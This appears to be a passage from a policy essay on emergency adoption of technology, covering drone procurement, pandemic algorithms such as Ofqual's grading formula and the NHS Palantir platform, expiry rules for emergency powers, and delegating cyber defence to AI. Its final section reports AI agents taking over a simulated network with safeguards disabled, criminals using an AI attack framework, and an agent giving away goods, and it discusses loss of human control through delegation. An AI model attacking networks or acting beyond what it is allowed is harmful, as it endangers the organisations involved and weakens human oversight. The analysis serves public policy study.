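Part of the argument for acting early is that a country at war can suspend a tender quickly but needs months or years to build a battery plant and train operators. Travis Metz, who has run both Drone Dominance and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, says that American production of cheap drones started from "basically zero". Ukraine expects to build 10 million drones in 2026, according to AviationPros, while Drone Dominance aims to buy about 250,000 by the end of 2027. Delay can also do harm once fighting has started, as the Marines' unanswered request of 2005 shows.

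This is a strong reason to order drones in peacetime and a weaker one to skip their review. The two-threshold model shows why. In the invented hospital example, a year's review prevented 90 points of expected harm, and a year's delay cost 360 points during the crisis. Suppose that a weapon has the same values in wartime but no benefit in peacetime. If war, when it comes, begins at the start of the review, skipping the review pays only when:

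probability of war × 360 > 90

Buying before the review is finished is therefore justified only if the chance of war in the coming year exceeds 25%. A government that puts that chance at 5% should wait for the review, but Ukraine should not wait because it is already at war. Supporters of speed can argue that early orders also get factories running sooner, which would raise the loss from delay above 360. But a government can often start production with a small order and finish the review before placing a large one. The four rounds of Drone Dominance partly follow this approach.

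The harm that review prevents may also be greater in peacetime. In Ukraine, a unit that receives a bad drone usually finds out within days and stops ordering it. An American drone with the same fault could sit in a warehouse for years and fail on the first day of a war, along with thousands of others from the same batch. Even good drones become outdated in storage. A model that beat every jammer in the 2026 trials may be easy to jam by 2029. Stacie Pettyjohn, of the Center for a New American Security, told AviationPros that the forces want solutions in huge numbers while the solutions they need are changing rapidly.

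The Pentagon has tried to imitate combat feedback. The Defense Innovation Unit's director testified that companies that win orders work with military test units and revise their drones every week or month (West, 2026). These units can find faulty batteries and confusing controls, but they cannot reproduce an enemy who studies each model to defeat it. American forces also have some combat experience. The Pentagon sent more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems to the command responsible for the Middle East in 2026, but only about 1,300 were attack drones (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*).

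Buyers can also use Ukraine's combat experience by buying its drones or by sending their own to be tested at the front. A Ukrainian programme has offered such testing to foreign companies since 2025. The Pentagon says it is interested in Ukrainian companies because their products are the most battlefield-tested in the world. But if a company has to replace Chinese motors, radios and chips to meet American rules, the original drone's combat record is only partial evidence of how well the modified version will work.

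Feedback is even scarcer for the AI planning tools in the January 2026 strategy. A trial can show whether a drone hits its target, but a staff that uses AI to draft a campaign plan may never fight that campaign and learn whether the advice was good. War games can expose some bad advice if the department gives its testers the time and people to run them.

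## Algorithms put to use in the pandemic: prognosis, exam grades and health data

Researchers could check many of the algorithms adopted during the COVID-19 pandemic more easily than an army can check AI planning tools. Scientists published hundreds of models to diagnose the disease or predict its course, but most were too unreliable to use. England's exam regulator set grades with a formula that lasted four days. The National Health Service (NHS) put its pandemic data on a commercial platform that is due to run until 2029. These systems date from 2020 or earlier, so their accuracy does not show how accurate present AI is.

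### Models that predicted who would fall ill

In early 2020, doctors had to decide quickly whom to admit and who might need a ventilator, and researchers offered them prediction models. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues reviewed these models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020) and updated the review until 2022. By 7 April 2020 there were already 66 models. The reviewers rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the study behind a model could have made the model look better than it was, and recommended none for use.

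The final version covers 731 models and tests of models, and assesses in detail the 606 that predicted who would catch the disease or how patients would fare. Of these, 545 (90%) had a high risk of bias, 32 an unclear risk and 29 a low risk. The most common fault was too little data. The median sample had 414 people, and the median number who had the predicted outcome, such as death, was 74. With so few cases, it is easy to fit a model to coincidences instead of real patterns.

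The reviewers compared accuracy with the C index, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a model that always gives the higher risk to the patient who does worse. Among studies with a low risk of bias, new models scored between 0.77 and 0.93, but models that other researchers tested on new data scored only 0.56 to 0.78. Five models performed adequately: QCovid for the general population, PRIEST for triage in emergency departments, and the ISARIC4C Deterioration, Carr and Xie models for patients in hospital. QCovid's developers had built it from millions of English patient records, and in February 2021 the NHS used it to add about 1.7 million people to the list of patients advised to shield at home.

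Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans did worse. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 studies, judged 415 relevant from their titles and abstracts, and kept 61 after checking their quality. They concluded that none of the models was fit for clinical use.

One common fault was a difference between the infected and uninfected groups that had nothing to do with the disease. Some studies took their COVID-19 scans from adults and their comparison scans from children, so a model could succeed by telling adults from children. Differences between hospitals can cause the same problem. Suppose hospital A supplies 90 of 100 infected scans and 10 of 100 uninfected ones, and hospital B supplies the rest. A model that labels every scan from hospital A infected and every scan from hospital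 B uninfected will be right 90% of the time, but it will be useless at hospital A because it will label every patient there infected.

Another fault was testing a model on images used to train it. One team claimed to have tested its model on an outside dataset, without realising that this dataset included two others used in training. A model can do well on such a test by memorising images. Most of the studies, 47 of the 61, tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data.

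Both reviews assess published research and don't measure how many doctors relied on these models. About 160 of the 381 new prognostic models were available in a usable form, such as a web calculator, so some doctors may have tried them. The diagnostic models soon lost much of their purpose because laboratory tests became widely available after the summer of 2020.

### The Epic Deterioration Index

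Hospitals did use a model that many of them already had, the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes from the company behind the failed sepsis tool. It combines measurements such as heart rate and blood oxygen into a score of how likely a patient is to get worse, and updates the score every 15 minutes. At least 100 American hospital systems have used it, according to *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*.

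Epic had developed the index on patients without COVID-19, but in spring 2020 dozens of hospitals applied it to COVID-19 patients before anyone had published a test of how well it worked for them. The index was already part of the hospitals' records software, so no official had to waive a rule. The hospitals skipped only their own check that it suited a new disease.

Later tests found that Epic's model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as it ranked other patients. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* gives it a score of 0.803 across 607 hospital stays with COVID-19, on a measure equivalent to the C index. A rival model, PICTURE, scored 0.849, but the researchers who made the comparison had also developed PICTURE. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines seven studies covering 542,983 hospital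 stays and reports a pooled score of 0.79, close to the 0.80 that Epic had reported.

A score that ranks patients well by risk can still produce many false alarms. In one COVID-19 study in the meta-analysis, an alarm at a score of 69 caught 39% of the patients who deteriorated, and 74% of the alarms were correct. In a 2024 study of general patients, an alarm at 41 caught half of the cases, but only 6% of the alarms were correct. The lower threshold explains part of the difference. COVID-19 patients also deteriorated far more often, in 20.6% of stays in the PICTURE study compared with 4.2% for other patients. As with antibody tests, the rarer the condition, the larger the share of positive results that are false. A hospital that chose its threshold during the epidemic would therefore need to choose again afterwards.

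*Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5 million of the index's scores for 13,737 patients. Single scores predicted deterioration acceptably, but accuracy was poor when the researchers judged each hospital stay as a whole, and it was worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Researchers were still testing the index in 2023 and 2024, so it seems to have outlasted the emergency, but their studies do not show how many hospitals still act on its scores.

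### England's exam grades

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's school exams in England. Students were to receive the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to the *Executive summary* of an interim report by Ofqual, the exam regulator. Each school submitted a grade for every student in every subject and ranked its students. *Summer 2020 grades Guidance for Teachers Students Parents and Carers* (2020), published by Ofqual, explained that Ofqual would then standardise the grades to make them comparable between schools. Without this step, students with strict teachers could have lost university places to students with lenient teachers. Ministers had also told Ofqual to keep the national results close to those of earlier years.

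Ofqual's full report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, calls the method the "direct centre-level performance approach". For each grade in each subject, the formula predicted what share of a school's students should receive it:

P = C + r(q − p)

*C* is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. The rest of the formula adjusts for differences between year groups. Ofqual used students' earlier exam results to estimate the share who would normally get the grade, both for the 2020 students (*q*) and for the school's past students (*p*). The adjustment was smaller if fewer of the 2020 students had earlier results on record (*r*). Students then received the available grades in rank order, highest first. Ofqual did not use teachers' grades for large classes.

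The method worked badly for small classes. In an invented example, a school enters five students for physics every year. Over the past three years, its 15 students got three As, six Bs, three Cs and three Ds. The 2020 class has similar earlier results, so the formula allows one A, two Bs, one C and one D.

| Rank | Teacher's grade | Formula's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A* | A |
| 2 | A | B |
| 3 | B | B |
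| 4 | B | C |
| 5 | C | D |

Four of the five students drop a grade. The best student cannot get an A*, however good she is, because nobody at the school got one in the past three years. Somebody must get a D, although the teacher did not think anyone deserved one. Each student is a fifth of the class, so one unusually able student would greatly change the distribution of grades.

Ofqual therefore kept the teacher's grades for classes of up to five, blended the two methods for classes of up to 15, and used the formula alone for larger ones. It measured class size by averaging present and past entries. The physics students would have kept their teacher's grades, but in a class of 20 with the same proportions, 16 students would have dropped a grade. The exception was statistically sensible, but it favoured private schools, where small classes are more common. At A level, the exams that decide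 university places, the share of grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives.

When the A-level results came out on 13 August, 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' grades, most of them by one grade. Students protested, and many lost university places. Scotland had abandoned a similar system on 11 August. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave in and agreed to give students the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher, as *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains.

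Many of the lower grades may have been right. Teachers' grades were far higher than the results of any earlier year, and keeping national standards steady meant lowering many of them. But the formula could not identify which students in a school deserved the lower grade. Ofqual had tested its method on the 2019 results, using students' actual exam marks to rank them. In 2020 it had only the teachers' rankings, so the tests probably overstated the method's accuracy. In April, the Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts to advise on the method, but it objected to a confidentiality agreement that it thought would prevent them from discussing the method publicly.

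Exams were cancelled again in 2021, and this time England used teachers' grades without a formula. Ordinary exams returned in 2022.

### From a £1 contract to a national data platform

In March 2020 the NHS began building a COVID-19 data store, which let officials see in one place how many beds, ventilators and staff each hospital had. The health secretary issued notices that required NHS bodies to share confidential patient information for pandemic-related purposes. The American data company Palantir supplied the software for £1, then expanded its work through a series of larger agreements.

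| Date | Agreement with Palantir | Value |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Three-month trial | £1 |
| December 2020 | Two-year contract | £23 million |
| January 2023 | Six-month extension | £11.5 million |
| June 2023 | Contract for the move to a new platform | £25 million |
| November 2023 | Federated Data Platform, for up to seven years | Up to £330 million |

The emergency notices on data sharing expired in June 2022, but the software stayed in place. The opposite happened with American rapid purchasing after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when the organisations closed but the legal shortcuts remained.

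Only the last agreement followed an open competition. A health minister told Parliament that any supplier could bid and that several assessors judged the offers against clear criteria, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). The Palantir-led consortium still had an advantage because NHS staff had used its software for more than three years. It is reasonable to accept a nearly free trial in an emergency, but the trial lets the supplier learn what the customer needs before its rivals can.

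The new platform links hospital records and runs applications for tasks such as scheduling operations and discharging patients. By June 2026, 139 NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and other services) were officially "live" on it, but 52 of them did not use any of its applications, according to The Week's *Palantir's controversial NHS contract*. The government has not formally made the platform compulsory, but in its planning framework it expects every provider to start using it by 2028/29, according to Parallel Parliament.

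Nobody has shown convincingly how much the platform helps. According to The Week, NHS England credited its discharge tool with a 15% fall in delayed discharges, but the Health Foundation, a think tank, found no noticeable improvement compared with hospitals that did not use it. NHS England has since removed its claims that the platform cut waiting lists and now admits that it cannot draw conclusions about cause and effect, according to an article from The Register reposted on SoylentNews.

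Palantir's executive vice-chair has said the software will produce £150 million in benefits by the end of the decade, or £5 for every pound spent (The London Economic's *Ministers look to scrap Palantir's £330m NHS contract*). At that ratio, spending would be £30 million, less than a tenth of the contract's maximum value, so the calculation must either leave out much of the cost or be based on the NHS spending far less than the maximum.

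Many objections concern Palantir itself, which also works for American immigration enforcement and the Israeli military. MPs on the health committee warned that distrust of the company could lead patients to withhold their data. As health secretary, Wes Streeting said that the NHS ran the system and that Palantir did not see patient data. In June 2026, however, a minister apologised after NHS England gave the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on patient confidentiality, incorrect information about access to the platform. Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026) reports that she called it a documentation error that had not affected the safeguards.

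The government could have ended the contract in early 2027. In July 2026 the health committee urged ministers to start assessing alternatives so that a replacement could be ready by then. By November, a review had concluded that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, Novara Media reported in *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). That may have been true, but ministers had so little time partly because they had not prepared a replacement earlier. According to the blogger europeanpowell in *One end date is not an exit*, the campaign group Foxglove also argues that the contract obliges Palantir to provide support for up to 24 months after termination. If so, ministers could have ended the contract without an abrupt switch.

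On 16 November, the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would run until March 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search for a successor will begin in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months. If the search begins after September, it will finish after the contract ends, and the NHS may need another extension. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid. Imperial College London's independent evaluation of the platform is also due in 2029, probably too late to influence the choice.

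### Why the three ended differently

The exam formula was the easiest to challenge because hundreds of thousands of people got its results on the same morning, and schools knew which grades it had changed. They couldn't tell whether those changes were wrong, since nobody had sat the exams. A doctor using the Epic index sees one patient at a time, and if an alarm prompts treatment and the patient recovers, a correct warning looks like a false one. Only researchers with thousands of records can tell how often the index is wrong. Errors in judging the NHS platform are even harder to find, because waiting lists also depend on staff, money and the number of sick people.

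England could drop the formula within days because schools had already submitted the teachers' grades. Using them required no new system, although they were unusually high and left some universities with more students than planned. A hospital can likewise ignore the Epic index and rely on nurses and simpler warning scores. A trust that has moved its scheduling to Palantir's platform has to move it somewhere else before it can stop using the platform. In the two-threshold model, such a trust has a high removal cost, while the 52 trusts that use no applications have almost none.

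The suppliers also had different interests. Ofqual designed the formula itself and had no sales to protect. Epic sells the index as part of a much larger records system, so a hospital that stops using the index remains a customer. Palantir earns money as long as the NHS keeps its subscription. According to TechRadar's *Government considers break clause in Palantir’s £330 million NHS data contract*, the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley says the contract leaves the NHS with no software or intellectual property when it ends. Frith has said the next tender will focus on open standards, which would make it easier to move data and applications to another company.

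## Rules that force a return to normal

England dropped its exam formula because ministers gave in to protests. Legislators can also write a law so that an emergency power ends unless someone renews it. How well this works depends on what happens if nobody acts, who can renew the power, and how much effort renewal takes.

| Design | If nobody acts | Who can keep the power going |
|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | It ends after six months | Nobody |
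| Israel's state of emergency | It ends after a year at most | A simple majority in parliament, any number of times |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Emergency regulations end after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them | Ministers, by making new regulations |
| UK Coronavirus Act 2020 | Most temporary provisions end after two years | Ministers, for up to six months at a time, with Parliament's approval |
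| US National Emergencies Act 1976 | An emergency ends after a year | The president alone |
| FDA emergency declarations | They continue | Nobody needs to act |

### Short limits

The Roman Republic had the strictest limit. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the two consuls, who headed the government, to appoint a dictator with wide military and police powers. A consul could not appoint himself, so both had a reason to refuse unless the danger was real. The dictator depended on the Senate for money and left office within six months, and nobody could extend his term. According to *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), an essay by a Yale law professor, about 90 men held the office over 300 years and none overstayed. But Sulla and Julius Caesar later won civil wars and held the title without the six-month limit.

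Ackerman doubts that modern states could copy the Roman rule, because voters choose experienced leaders and would not want to replace them during a crisis. But a leader who stays in office has a reason to prolong the emergency, and an expiry date does little to prevent this if renewal is easy. Israel's law limits an emergency to one year, but a simple majority in parliament can renew it any number of times. The country has been under an official state of emergency since its creation in 1948.

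Britain's Civil Contingencies Act sets a much shorter limit. Ministers can make emergency regulations at once, but must put them before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days even if they do. Ministers can make new ones, but must return to Parliament each time. The government had a fair reason not to use this Act against COVID-19, since it had time to pass a new law, but that choice also meant it did not need a vote every month.

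The new law, the Coronavirus Act, had the two-year limit that applied to remote criminal hearings. The House of Commons also voted every six months on whether to keep the Act's temporary provisions. If MPs had voted against, ministers would have had to end the provisions within 21 days. MPs voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and agreed without a count in October 2021. They had to accept or reject the provisions together, so an MP who disliked the power to detain infectious people could not vote against it without also voting against changes to sick pay.

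### Majorities that rise over time

Ackerman proposed making each renewal harder than the last. The government could act alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature was not sitting. After that, the emergency would end unless enough legislators voted to continue it. In a house with 435 seats, such as the US House of Representatives, the numbers would be:

| Period | Share needed to continue | Votes needed | Members who could end it |
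|---|---|---|---|
| First two or three months | Simple majority | 218 | 218 |
| Next two months | 60% | 261 | 175 |
| Next two months | 70% | 305 | 131 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 348 | 88 |

The frequent votes would remind the public that the powers were temporary. The rising threshold would also make it harder for a governing party to present itself as the country's saviour, because it would soon need the opposition's votes. A president who expected to need those votes would have reason to use the powers cautiously from the start.

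The proposal leaves open whether the percentages apply to all members or only to those who vote. The 330 MPs who supported the Coronavirus Act in September 2020 were 93% of those voting, but only 51% of the House of Commons. Their votes would have met even the final threshold if it applied only to those voting, but would have fallen short of the 60% threshold if it applied to all members.

The more serious problem is that a minority could end powers that the country still needs, or demand concessions for keeping them. When Ukraine's parliament extended martial law in October 2026, the 293 votes in favour came to 65% of its 450 seats. Under Ackerman's rule, martial law would have ended in the middle of an invasion. The rule suits emergencies that fade within months. Ackerman designed it for occasional terrorist attacks, which he thought did not threaten the survival of a Western democracy,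 and he conceded that no legal structure would protect civil liberties if attacks became too frequent.

Other lawyers would avoid special emergency rules altogether. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, a reply to Ackerman, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) criticise talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of peril. Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet suggest that officials who believe they must break the law in a crisis should do so openly and ask the public to approve it afterwards. If the public refuses, the officials may be liable for what they did. This proposal also makes inaction count against the emergency measure, and it leaves no precedent for later governments. Ackerman objects that officials who take pride in breaking the law during a panic may not stop.

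### How the National Emergencies Act failed

In the early 1970s, a US Senate committee discovered that four national emergencies were in force. It had set out to study the only one it knew of, which President Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, according to Little, writing for History.com. Congress responded by passing the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

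According to POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, the National Emergencies Act contained three main safeguards. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress could end one at any time by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. While an emergency lasted, each house had to meet every six months to consider ending it. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves" to face the problem.

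The Supreme Court removed Congress's power to end an emergency without the president's signature. In *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* (1983), it ruled that Congress could not override executive decisions by a vote that bypassed the president. Two years later, Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. This made a large difference, although Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that Congress and a president who disagreed would reach the same impasse either way. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators can keep an emergency going. In 2019, both houses voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Under the original rule, either vote would have ended the emergency.

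Congress neglected the six-month reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held two in 1980, under a chairman who had helped shape the Act. The service found no public record of Congress discussing whether to end an emergency again until the Congress of 2005–06. Missing a review had no consequence, and the emergency continued. Both houses now seem to treat the rule as allowing a vote rather than requiring one. Each house can also suspend the Act's procedures for itself, as the House did in 2019 for any further resolution on the border emergency.

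By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law, the April 2023 resolution that ended the COVID-19 emergency. On 11 February 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives passed another, *H. J. Res. 72* (2026), to end the emergency that President Trump had used to impose tariffs on Canadian goods. The Senate also had to pass it, and the president could veto it.

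That left the yearly expiry. The president can prevent it by publishing a notice and sending it to Congress, according to the Act's text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. The oldest emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) renewed it shortly before its 47th anniversary, because relations with Iran had not returned to normal and the two countries were still carrying out agreements from 1981. These reasons support a long-term foreign policy, which Congress could put into ordinary law. But powers that depend on an emergency normally end with it, so a president who wants to keep the 1979 measures has to renew the emergency.

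About 50 emergencies are probably in force. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gave the number as 48 by March 2026. That August, President Trump declared another over foreign equipment in the power grid, according to *Trump Declares National Emergency to Protect Power Systems From Foreign Threats* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's report of a White House statement. Aftergood's *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (2019) reported a Congressional Research Service count of 30 in February 2019. An exact total is difficult because the status of some emergencies is unclear. For example, no president seems to have ended or continued one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in April 1980.

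In September 2026, President Trump also renewed the emergency that George W. Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a Treasury official under Bush, who wrote that nobody had planned for a related sanctions programme to become permanent, but "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic".

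Critics on both left and right want to change the default. Somin (2026) writes in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that presidents have too often tried to turn these powers into blank checks. In October 2024, groups ranging from the American Civil Liberties Union to Americans for Prosperity called for reform in a joint letter, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*. The proposed ARTICLE ONE Act would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2019) reported that the 2019 version had 18 Republican cosponsors in the Senate while a Republican was president.

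A draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) keeps the limit of 30 calendar days, whereas a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would allow 20 days on which each house sits. Calendar days are stricter because they include recesses, so an emergency could expire while members were away. If only sitting days counted, a long recess could keep an emergency in force for months.

### Whether expiry dates work

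The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Presidents made the first 33 between November 1979 and 14 September 2001, long enough ago to allow a rough count of how they ended.

| What happened to the first 33 emergencies | Number |
|---|---|
| A president ended it by order | 22 |
| Still in force in June 2026 | 9 |
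| Expired because nobody renewed it | 1 |
| No record of either an end or a renewal | 1 |

The emergency that expired in 2013 protected Russian property connected with uranium taken from nuclear weapons, and a newer emergency already covered the same property. The yearly deadline has therefore ended almost no emergency that a president wanted to keep. Presidents chose to end two thirds of the emergencies, but in at least four cases the same order declared a new emergency on a similar subject. Most of the 33 emergencies concern sanctions or export controls, so they are weaker evidence about rules for hospitals or courts.

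Expiry dates did more to restore the normal rules when someone other than a power's main user had to renew it, as with video hearings in federal criminal courts and most state licensing waivers for doctors. Congress kept renewing surveillance powers and Medicare telehealth, but even these sometimes lapsed when it could not agree.

Jacob Gersen's work on temporary legislation suggests that expiry dates are useful even where the legislature usually renews the law. Legislators know least about a new risk when they first respond to it, and an expiry date makes them decide again once they know more. But each renewal takes up their time and gives lobbyists another opportunity to influence the law. This is an argument about incentives, and it does not show how often legislators use what they have learned.

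About nine in ten constitutions worldwide have emergency provisions. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared these provisions and found that basic rights suffer more after a natural disaster where an emergency is easier to declare. To their surprise, they also found that disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the government greater advantages in an emergency. They think governments may use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Countries with looser rules may differ in other ways, and neither finding isolates the effect of an expiry date. Still, the findings weaken the assumption that stronger emergency powers save lives.

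### Gaps and routine renewals

Deadlines can harm people who depend on a measure, as the telehealth lapses did, and frequent deadlines create more opportunities for such lapses. Suppose each renewal has a 5% chance of failing because of an unrelated political dispute. The chance of at least one accidental lapse in five years is then 23% with yearly renewals (1 − 0.95⁵) and 64% with renewals every three months (1 − 0.95²⁰).

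Frequent deadlines can also make renewal routine. If Congress had to approve about 50 emergencies every year, each house would vote on one almost every week. Congress would probably combine them into a single bill, leaving members with the same choice MPs faced over the Coronavirus Act.

A law can reduce both problems by requiring an evaluation before the vote and by ending the measure in stages. Suppose a permission lasts two years. An evaluator publishes its findings after 15 months, and the legislature must vote by the end of month 18. If it doesn't, no new users can join, but existing users keep the permission until the end of month 24. This gives legislators six months to act if they missed the vote by accident.

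The National Emergencies Act ended the powers that depended on old emergencies two years after it became law. The delay gave agencies time to prepare, and legal proceedings already under way could continue. The two-year period started automatically because Congress had put it in the statute. A notice period is a much weaker safeguard if an official decides when it starts, as with the FDA's COVID-19 device authorizations.

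Evaluations are also easy to ignore, and Congress did not make its telehealth extensions depend on any. A stronger rule would bar the legislature from voting on renewal until the evaluator had published its report. A legislature can usually waive its own rules, but it would have to do so openly.

### What a law cannot supply

Even a well-written deadline will fail if an institution cannot stop using the technology. The most important practical requirement is a working fallback, such as the teachers' grades that replaced England's exam formula. An army may have no fallback if its drone operators know only automatic guidance. Manual skills disappear unless some people keep practising them during the emergency, which is hard to arrange when staff are scarce.

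Institutions can also keep data after their permission to collect it ends. An institution that must delete its data needs a list of everyone who holds a copy, including contractors and other agencies. Someone outside the institution should then check that the data is gone, as Australia's privacy regulator committed to doing for the COVIDSafe app. If an emergency programme uses existing data, as Israel's infection tracing did, legislators should decide separately whether the original collection is still justified.

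Removing a technology also costs money, and the emergency budget has usually ended by then. In the invented hospital example, the hospital kept software that did 1 point more harm than good each month because removing it would have cost 120 points. If the government had set aside 120 points for the hospital to spend only on removal, the hospital would have removed the software. But this would have been poor value, because the government would have spent 120 points to avoid a loss of 60 over five years.

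It would be better to spend some of the money during the crisis on keeping a few nurses trained in the old method. If this cut the cost of removal from 120 points to 30, the monthly harm needed to justify removal would fall from 8 points to 6.5, below the actual 7, and the hospital would stop using the software. The training would be worthwhile if it cost less than 30 points.

Someone also has to judge whether the technology is worth keeping, and the people who chose it have a reason to defend their choice. The Health Foundation, for example, could not find the benefit that NHS England had claimed for its data platform. Internal evaluators can sometimes do this too, as when the FDA's own pharmacologists found the weakness in the case for hydroxychloroquine. Any evaluator needs access to the data and something to compare the technology with, such as a fallback that stays in use in some hospitals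 or courts.

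## Delegating decisions to AI in a crisis

A fallback helps only if people have time to use it, and in a cyberattack they may not. Attackers now use AI agents, systems that plan and carry out actions towards a goal with little supervision, and security agencies expect that defenders will need them too. An agent that disconnected part of a hospital's network without human approval would be making a decision that people used to make.

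### What agents can do in late 2026

In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of a simulated company network without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, this one contained no weaknesses planted for a model to find (AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026)). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break the network (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026)).

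The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models start deeper in the network than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, said the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026)).

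Criminals are already using agents in attacks. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a free program that connects language models to hacking tools. Attackers have used it since at least August 2026 against banks, governments, healthcare organisations and others. In some cases they gained administrator-level control less than three hours after choosing a target. Otto (2026) notes in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* that the FBI did not say how common this was.

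Agents can also fail in places where nobody has tested them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. By December 2025, its performance in Anthropic's offices had improved greatly, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Models have improved since then, but a hospital would take a similar risk if it relied on tests from another hospital's network.

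### Where urgency has widened access

On 12 October 2026, the British government said it was "urgently" putting the most advanced AI to work in cyber defence, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Two pilots had helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems. The government extended the programme partly to support longer-term use of AI across the public sector.

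OpenAI has given its cyber models to NATO, to the EU's cyber agency ENISA, to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and to Ukraine's digital ministry. NATO has used as many as 300 billion tokens (small units of text) in a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

Most of this widens access to the models but delegates little to them. The models look for flaws in software, and people check the results and decide what to do. In one European review, software maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. OpenAI chose which results to publish, and even a perfect record at finding flaws would be little evidence of whether a model should disconnect a working system.

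In the United States, urgency did not remove the usual obstacles to government use of AI. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). That month, federal technology officials said the White House had given them no clear direction on how to obtain and use Mythos, Anthropic's cyber-focused model (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, reportedly got full access in June but still lacked guidance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). Parts of the NSA reportedly lost access to a later version after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access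 after White House imposes limits*).

### How a crisis could make delegation last

A crisis might speed up the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because decisions become too fast for people to review and rivals are also delegating decisions to AI. Institutions may then lose the staff and skills they need to take those decisions back, and later decisions may build on those the AI has already made.

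Speed is a strong reason to delegate some decisions to AI. An intrusion can go from first entry to data theft in minutes, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says there that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a working system offline can still take an hour. This justifies letting AI handle the first hour of a response. People still have time to decide how long a system should stay offline and how to restore it. A hospital can also shorten the delay without AI by deciding in advance who may disconnect which systems. Roth's own solution is to remove unneeded services, accounts and connections so that attackers have less to reach.

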